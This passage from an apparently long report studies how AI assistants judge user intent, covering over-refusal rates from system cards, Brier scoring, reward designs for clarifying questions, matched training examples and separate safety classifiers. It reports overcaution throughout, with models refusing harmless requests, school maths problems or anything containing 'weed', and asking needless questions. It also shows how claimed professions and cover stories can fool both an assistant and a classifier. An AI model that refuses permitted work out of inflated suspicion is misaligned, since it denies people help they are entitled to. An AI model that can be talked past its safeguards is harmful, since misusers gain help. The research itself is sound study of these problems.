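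The main finding is more robust than these details, since prompts also affected *c* more than *d'* among the ten models with full data and among all 13 on the shared requests. A developer who adds "be careful with unclear requests" to a system prompt should therefore expect a more cautious model, but not necessarily one that is better at recognising who is dangerous.

### Scoring a stated probability

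A model can be good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones and still be wrong about how likely harm is. Its suspicion is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often users actually mean harm. For example, of all the users it gives a 5% chance of meaning harm, about one in 20 should mean it. To test this, a developer would ask the model for a probability for each user and compare these probabilities with what the users turned out to intend.

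The usual measure is the Brier score,

(1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *N* is the number of users, *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave for user *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that user meant harm and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the true chance is *q* and the model says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first part depends on what the model says, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or by playing down its suspicion.

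Suppose 1,000 people send a request and ten of them mean harm. A model flags nine of the ten and 99 (10%) of the 990 honest users, for a total of 108. The table compares four ways of turning these flags into probabilities.

| Approach | Probability for the 108 flagged users | Probability for the other 892 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 0% | 0% | 0.0100 |
| Give everyone the base rate | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 |
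| Treat a flag as an even chance | 50% | 0% | 0.0280 |
| Match the real frequencies | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0092 |

The last two approaches flag the same people, so they have the same *d'*. The third scores about three times as badly because it is six times too suspicious of the people it flags. If misuse would do five times as much harm as an honest answer does good, the assistant should refuse when the probability of misuse is above about 17%. At that threshold, the third approach would wrongly turn away 99 honest users whom the fourth would help.

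*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score to study models that judge safety. The score equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the probabilities separate the cases, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. In the example, the last two approaches both have a separation term of 0.0007 and an uncertainty of 0.0099, so nearly all the difference between their scores comes from the calibration error, which is 0.0188 for the third approach and practically zero for the fourth.

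Trusting everyone scores almost as well as the best approach because malice is rare. A model can score 0.01 here while ignoring the request, though the same score would be excellent for an election forecaster. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a test of forecasting on prediction-market questions, therefore also reports a skill score, which compares the model with a forecaster who always gives the base rate. By that measure, the calibrated approach in the table is 6.6% better than the base rate, and trusting everyone is 1% worse.

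How the tester asks for the probability matters too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has models state their confidence in multiple-choice answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model refuses or gives an unreadable reply, the benchmark assigns it a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving those cases out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. A test of suspicion would need a similar rule, perhaps treating a missing answer as if the model had given the base rate. It would also need a finer scale than whole percentages, which can't distinguish one dangerous user in 1,000 from one in a million.

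### The missing record of intent

Calculating a Brier score requires an outcome, *yᵢ*, for every user, and developers almost never have one. Most people who ask about poisons do nothing afterwards that anybody would notice. Later behavior also may not reveal what a user intended when they asked, because someone who meant harm may lose interest, and someone who meant none may come to intend it a month later after a quarrel with a flatmate.

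Other kinds of risk are easier to score than a user's intent. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's response to estimate the chance that the full response will be unsafe. It checks these estimates by having the model continue each opening 16 times. Researchers can't rerun a user's situation 16 times to see how often someone gets hurt, so a test of suspicion needs a substitute for intent.

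Testers can instead invent the user, writing the same request with an innocent purpose and with a harmful one, as CASE-Bench does with different contexts, so that they know the right label. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about eating disorders, varying the context, cues about gender and the user's disclosures. Some of the disclosures are misleading, which is useful because most tests assume that users tell the truth. An automatic detector classed 64.30% of the responses as total refusals, 35.46% as no refusal and 0.24% as partial refusals.

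Paired contexts can show whether a model reacts to evidence in the right direction, but not whether its suspicion is at the right level, because the tester decides how many of the users are malicious. The flag in the Brier example is right about one time in 12, but it would be right nine times in ten in a test where half the users are malicious. A model that learned its probabilities from such a test would be far too suspicious of real users, although its *d'* would be the same in both settings.

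Annotators can instead read real conversations and estimate, as a reasonable person would, how likely each user is to mean harm. This works for ambiguous messages that no tester would think of writing. But it measures agreement with the annotators, who can't see the user's intent either. If they all find blunt working-class English threatening, a model that shares their prejudice will look calibrated. Gupta and Tanwisuth's rater and automated judge disagreed on almost a third of responses when judging only what the assistant had done, and judging what a stranger intends is harder. A developer should collect several estimates for each conversation and record both their average and their spread.

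Confirmed abuse cases provide the most reliable evidence of what users intended. If police or a developer's investigators have established that someone planned an attack, the developer can replay that person's earlier messages and see when the model would have become suspicious. These cases are few, though, and they leave out people who were never caught. If the developer's own detector found most of them, a test built on them will also exaggerate how good the detector is.

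No one confirms which users are honest, but a random sample of ordinary users can stand in for honest ones. Suppose one user in 1,000 means harm, and a detector flags 90% of those users and 1% of the rest. Treating the whole sample as honest would put the false-alarm rate at 1.09% instead of 1%. A developer could therefore estimate the hit rate from confirmed cases of harmful intent and the false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic, though the estimated hit rate would be too high. To work out how likely a flagged user is to mean harm, the developer would still need the base rate, which is the share of all users who mean harm.

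### What a full test would count

A test that scores only refusals would miss most of the ways an assistant acts on suspicion, even if its labels were perfect. Four additional measurements would help.

| What to count | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Needless questions | Continue the chat once with a convincing answer and once with a poor one, and check whether the assistant's response changes. |
| Missing questions | Add the fact that the assistant didn't ask for. If graders now think a different response is right, and the user could have waited, it should have asked. |
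| Changes after an answer | Have honest and malicious simulated users explain themselves, with some of the malicious ones copying an honest explanation. |
| Differences between groups | Send the same requests from users who differ in name, dialect or what they reveal about themselves. |

The first two counts need to be reported together, since an assistant can avoid needless questions by never asking any. The third would also correct the main weakness in the "Clarify" result. The tester could calculate *d'* from the assistant's final responses, with and without questions allowed. If *d'* is higher with questions, they help the assistant tell users apart. If only *c* changes, they only make it more or less likely to help. CarryOnBench already tracks how models respond as users explain themselves, but all its simulated users are honest.

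Calculating *d'* and *c* separately for each group of users would show what has gone wrong. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones from most users. If the rates for people who write in a second language are 95% and 18%, the model refuses them on less evidence. If the rates are 80% and 20%, *c* is still zero but *d'* has dropped to 1.68, so the model is worse at telling these users' safe requests from their unsafe ones. Lowering its suspicion would fix the first problem, but in the second case it would reduce wrongful refusals only by letting through more unsafe requests.

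Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is a suitable template. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Testers also have to vary the wording of the instructions. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of needless refusals with different user personas, several models refused more often when the instructions allowed them not to answer. With such instructions, Llama 2 13B refused 74.29% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 39.65% on a task about rating offensiveness. Those models are old, but a tester who used only one wording could still mistake an effect of that wording for unequal treatment, or miss unequal treatment that another wording would reveal.

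### What system cards report

Developers publish some safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports tests of single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It shows how often harmful requests got a harmless response and how often the model refused harmless ones. Anthropic ran each test on the model alone and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer service.

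| Model | Harmless responses, bare model | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, bare model | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The card doesn't give *d'* or *c*, but the rates allow a rough estimate. With the system prompt added, Opus 5's *d'* goes from 4.9 to 4.8 and its *c* from 0.66 to 0.21. Sonnet 5's *d'* goes from 4.4 to 4.6 and its *c* from 0.34 to −0.12. As in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the prompt mainly makes the models more willing to refuse. The estimates are rough because a harmless response can be a safe redirection rather than a refusal.

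These very high values of *d'* come from fairly easy requests. The harmless ones deal with sensitive subjects, but Anthropic considers them clearly appropriate to answer, much like the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench. Fable 5.1 may also sometimes refuse needlessly despite its measured rate of 0%. If it did so once in 1,000 requests on average, a test with 1,000 requests would have a 37% chance of finding no cases.

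The requests labeled harmful are not all clear-cut. Fable 5.1's lower score on the bare model comes mostly from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flags many such answers even when they discourage drug use. A clinic that works with people who inject drugs might consider the same answer good practice, so part of the measured failure comes from disagreement about what counts as harm.

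Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on ambiguous requests, which matter most for judging suspicion, but the model's card gives no separate rate for them. Anthropic's February card for Opus 4.6 had a section on ambiguous contexts and another on harder harmless requests.

The best evidence in the September card on how Fable 5.1 handles unclear intent comes from longer conversations. Anthropic's policy experts found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, but they don't report how often. On suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests that posed a potential risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations. With the claude.ai prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout 94% of longer conversations. In a separate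 audit, the model accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic wrote in June that Sonnet 5 had improved in the "timing and calibration" of its engagement with potentially harmful requests, because it tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation. Raising concerns earlier is welcome, but it isn't calibration in the statistical sense, since a model that questioned every user in its first reply would also raise them early.

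Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) describes a model that seems less suspicious in cybersecurity. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. This looks like a change in *c*, which benefits both honest security workers and attackers.

The over-refusal rates also leave out Anthropic's separate classifiers, such as the one for biology, whose false alarms affect users too. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those sessions were presumably dangerous. But if just 1% of all sessions involved a false alarm, that would be a higher rate than the 0.59% of harmless requests that Fable 5 itself refuses on claude.ai.

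## Training calibrated suspicion

System prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses, so a developer who wants an assistant to judge intent better has to train it. Researchers have tried several methods that could be part of this training, including matched examples, rewards for good questions and reasoning from written policies. None of the studies below trained an assistant to question users who might lie, so a developer would have to combine these methods.

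### Examples that the wording can't settle

To stop a model from judging requests by their vocabulary, a developer can put the same request in several different conversations and label each conversation with the right response. The table shows this for the question "How long does fumigant gas stay dangerous in a closed room?"

| Earlier in the conversation | Right response |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Answer, with advice on airing the room |
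| The user is angry that a flatmate never opens the windows | The same answer |
| The user has fumigated a flat, and the tenant wants to return tonight | Ask which product they used and how they tested the air |
| The user has asked how to keep a flatmate from noticing the gas | Decline |
| The user has asked that, then claimed to work in pest control | Decline |

With these examples, the model can't get the label right by relying on the request, the anger or the profession alone.

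*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of this kind, built for testing rather than training. Each set has a benign, an unclear and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the unclear version. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent back sets in which a version sounded too innocent or too sinister. The wording still differs a little between versions, which leaves a model some verbal clues. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) avoids this by pairing the same text with either a safe or a risky image. A model judging these pairs rated the request 1.746 points less safe on a five-point scale when it came with the risky image.

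The developer should score each set as a whole. In Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, a model gets credit only if it handles both halves correctly, so one that always acts or always holds back scores zero. Averaging over individual answers can hide differences in consistency. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe on all three versions of a task.

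Their results also suggest how to label the unclear versions. Vague answers to the original question were often unsafe, because even a general account can reveal a weak point. Models answered unsafely much less often when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it.

Matched examples have worked well in training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate from 9.47% to 84.75% on the manipulative requests, but also from 2% to 74% on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

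In a separate comparison, they added pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. False refusals on new pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. That raises *d'* from about 1.8 to 2.9, so the model became better at telling the requests apart as well as more permissive. The harm was visible in these requests, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle users who hide their purpose.

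### Putting a price on questions

A simple reward for one conversation gives the assistant 1 point for helping an honest user, subtracts 20 for helping a malicious one, and subtracts *k* for each question it asks, whoever the user is.

| What the assistant does | Honest user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Helps at once | 1 | −20 |
| Declines at once | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then helps | 1 − *k* | −20 − *k* |
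| Asks, then declines | −*k* | −*k* |

Suppose the question works as well as the one about re-entering a fumigated room, which 90% of honest users and 30% of malicious ones answered convincingly. The assistant helps after a convincing answer and declines after any other. If *p* is the chance that the user means harm, the average rewards are:

- 1 − 21*p* for helping
- 0.9 − 6.9*p* − *k* for asking
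- 0 for declining

Asking is therefore best when *p* is above (0.1 + *k*)/14.1 and below (0.9 − *k*)/6.9. The table shows this range for several values of *k*, and how it changes if malicious users bluff successfully 60% of the time.

| Price of a question (*k*) | Ask if *p* is between (30% bluff successfully) | Ask if *p* is between (60% bluff successfully) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% and 13.0% | 1.2% and 7.0% |
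| 0.1 | 1.4% and 11.6% | 2.5% and 6.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% and 8.7% | Never |
| 0.5 | 4.3% and 5.8% | Never |
| 0.6 | Never | Never |

When there is no penalty for asking questions, the model should start asking once the chance of harm reaches 0.7%. With a penalty of 0.5, it should wait until the chance reaches 4.3% and help without asking below that. The developer could base the penalty on the share of honest users who give up when the assistant questions them. If one in ten leaves, a penalty of about 0.1 is reasonable.

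The range shrinks further if the assistant can give a safe completion, which scores 0.8 points with an honest user and −1 with a malicious one. A question that lowers the score by 0.1 points is then worth asking only when *p* is between 0.9% and 1.4%.

The mix of users in training matters as much as the penalties. Developers will want many malicious users, because a model learns little about them if they make up only one in a hundred, but too many would make the model far too suspicious. If half the simulated users are malicious and the real share is 1%, the developer can correct for this by giving each honest conversation 99 times the weight of a malicious one.

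### Simulated users who lie

To learn how useful a question is, the model needs users who answer it. Language models can play these users fairly well. When Zheng and colleagues had three annotators check a sample of their simulated messages, a majority rated 82.1% of the messages natural.

Like a full test, training would also need malicious users who lie. Those users would need to change their story when a lie fails. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes training an assistant against a second model that adapts its attacks to the assistant's replies, with every turn scored for safety, usefulness and faithfulness.

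Other simulated users should dodge the question with something like "It's for work, does it matter?" Some of these users have to be honest people with private reasons, or the model will learn that only poisoners are evasive.

### Training models to ask better questions

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer ambiguous trivia questions. The reward was accuracy (out of 100) minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word, and the model's instructions stated the penalty for a question. As that penalty rose from 0 to 2 to 20, the share of conversations in which the model asked a clarifying question fell from 54.8% to 42.7% to 18.3%. The model also adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training.

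Simply telling a model the penalty for asking a question worked less well. As the penalty rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 23.6% to 49.6%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 33.9% to 22.4%, but it overused long answers that covered several meanings.

Berant and colleagues also avoided rewarding lucky guesses. They worked out which action did best on average across all the meanings a question could have, and trained the model to choose it. This would matter even more for suspicion, because if one user in a hundred is malicious, reckless help earns full marks 99 times out of 100.

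An untrained model can be bad at judging when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a shopping task in which it had to work out which item a customer meant by a phrase like "that jacket". The reward was 1 for the right item and −1 for the wrong one, minus 0.1 per question. The model asked something on 51.9% of the turns that were already clear, and asked nothing on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to do something else, such as add an item to the basket. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

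Training the model to copy an ideal questioner raised the average to 0.938. But copying doesn't teach a model the penalty for asking a question, so it would keep asking at the same rate if the penalty changed. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, scored 0.940. The language model writes both a question and an answer, and a small added component learns from the reward which one to send. With BACE, the model learned to keep asking while more than one item was possible. It could check this easily because it had a list of the items, but nobody can give an assistant a complete list of a user's possible motives.

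In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for asking questions that another model graded highly on qualities such as relevance and clarity, regardless of whether the task succeeded. Success on tasks such as booking restaurants still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. In customer service, however, Deng and colleagues had found that rewarding well-rated questions produced worse results than asking none. A reward based on the final outcome is probably safer, since a polite and relevant question may not help complete the task.

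An assistant can also answer every likely meaning of a request instead of asking which one the user intended. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so their model writes a database query for each reading. They reward the model for covering all the valid answers when a request is ambiguous and for avoiding extra ones when it is clear.

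On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. It did worse on questions about a written passage. It found every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous ones, but only 40.7% of its answers to the clear ones were right, because it kept inventing other meanings.

Saparina and Lapata argue that for safety-sensitive requests, showing several readings is better than silently choosing one, but they didn't test this. One reading of a dangerous request may be that the user wants to poison someone, and an assistant that answered every reading would help them do it. The assistant would have to leave that reading out, which would make its reply a safe completion.

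All four of these studies used unclear tasks, not requests where the user might mean harm.

### Training on written policies

Work on policy reasoning has dealt directly with harmful requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that taught the company's o-series models the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a weaker model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one. The researchers remove the policy text before the weaker model trains on the reasoning, as in safe-completion training. According to *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), deliberative alignment reduced both jailbreaks and unjustified refusals.

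Later methods try to teach a policy without making the model overcautious. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-7B answer fewer harmless requests that sound alarming (81.6%, down from 94.4%) and lowered its score on a maths test from 53.4 to 40.4. With the PolicyAlign method, the maths score was 54.2, the model refused fewer harmless requests than with existing training methods, and no attack from a standard set succeeded.

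A written policy can also specify when a model should ask a question. One of Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts instructs the model to ask one question if a request is ambiguous in a way that matters for safety, and otherwise to answer or refuse. A developer could instead train a model on worked examples of this rule, including cases where a question would be pointless.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) comes closest to training suspicion over a whole conversation. At each turn, the model writes an assessment of what the user really wants, decides whether to comply or refuse, and then replies. One version of the reward depends on whether the decision fits the true nature of the conversation, which the developer knows in advance. The model can't choose to ask the user a question, but a developer could add that option and penalize its use, as in the reward above.

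### How the training goes wrong

An assistant may learn to ask a question and then help regardless of the answer. Under the reward above, this always earns *k* less than helping at once, so training should eliminate it. The habit can persist if a grader scores the question by itself or treats any question as a sign of caution. The test for needless questions would detect it, because the assistant would give the same help after a convincing answer, a poor one or "I'd rather not say".

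Matched examples can teach a model to accept any stated profession. If every harmless version in the data begins "I'm a nurse" and no harmful version does, the job title predicts the label perfectly. The data therefore needs to include malicious users who claim the same jobs and honest users who claim none.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) put the same 50 medical questions to models anonymously and as a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher. Those questions were harmless, but the same design with riskier ones would show whether a model becomes less cautious with anyone who types "As a physician".

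A single alarming word can also make a model too suspicious. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to reason from policies that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". Even harmless words can have this effect if they appear often enough in dangerous training examples.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, showed this by removing the harmful part of such examples. For instance, they changed a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about retrieving documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests. After training only on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones.

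After about 22,000 ordinary instructions were added to its training, the model still refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 harmless examples matched to the dangerous ones, it refused 0.99%. The matched examples also raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model on one test from 1.36% to 7.95%. A tester can look for hardening by replacing the alarming word with a neutral one, or by checking whether the model stays guarded after the user has explained the word and changed the subject.

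Suspicion of particular groups can come from the annotators. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had four people describe the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts and judge whether each was harmful. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched the original dataset's for 72% of the prompts.

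The study didn't examine prejudice, but with so few annotators, one who finds a dialect threatening could influence a large share of the labels. The developer can check for this before training by showing annotators the same message in several dialects. If the labels differ, the annotators should agree on one, and the developer should train the model on every version with that label. After training, the problem shows up as the model treating users differently when they send the same request.

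### The model or a separate classifier

Ferrao and colleagues used their data to train separate classifiers that judge a request before the assistant answers. The best one writes down the user's intent and then a label, and its reward depends on getting both right. It averaged an F1 score of 0.836 on five tests, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 without special training. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier takes about 25 milliseconds per request, a delay users would hardly notice.

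A developer can retrain a classifier without changing how the assistant writes, reasons or does maths. Users can't argue with the classifier, and a human reviewer can check the intent it writes down. Monitoring systems and reviewers can also compare a user's other chats and accounts, which the assistant may never see.

But a classifier like this one judges one prompt at a time and can't ask the user anything. Ferrao and colleagues caution that their gains may not carry over to complete assistants. A classifier's categories may also be too coarse. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the elections category in Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier, covers only false information about how elections work. It would miss a request for targeted political manipulation that contained no false claims.

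Training the assistant itself makes more sense for ordinary dual-use requests. The assistant can see the conversation, so it can ask about the room, give part of an answer, and change its mind when the user explains. But training it to be suspicious risks damaging everything else it does, as the refused maths problems show. BACE suggests a compromise in which the language model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small component decides which to send. The developer could then retrain the component without changing the model.

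A classifier is a sensible backstop for the most dangerous content, where no explanation from an unverified user would justify an answer. Human reviewers should continue to decide whether to report someone, since they can read the whole conversation and be held accountable for the result.

An assistant and a classifier used together will probably miss more malicious requests than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, because the same cover story may well fool both. If each misses 10% of malicious requests, together they would miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Three of Ferrao and colleagues' improved training methods all failed to correct about 30% of a simpler classifier's errors, especially on disguised and dual-use requests. Using both also increases false alarms. If each wrongly stops 1% of honest users, and rarely the same ones, nearly 2% will go without an answer.
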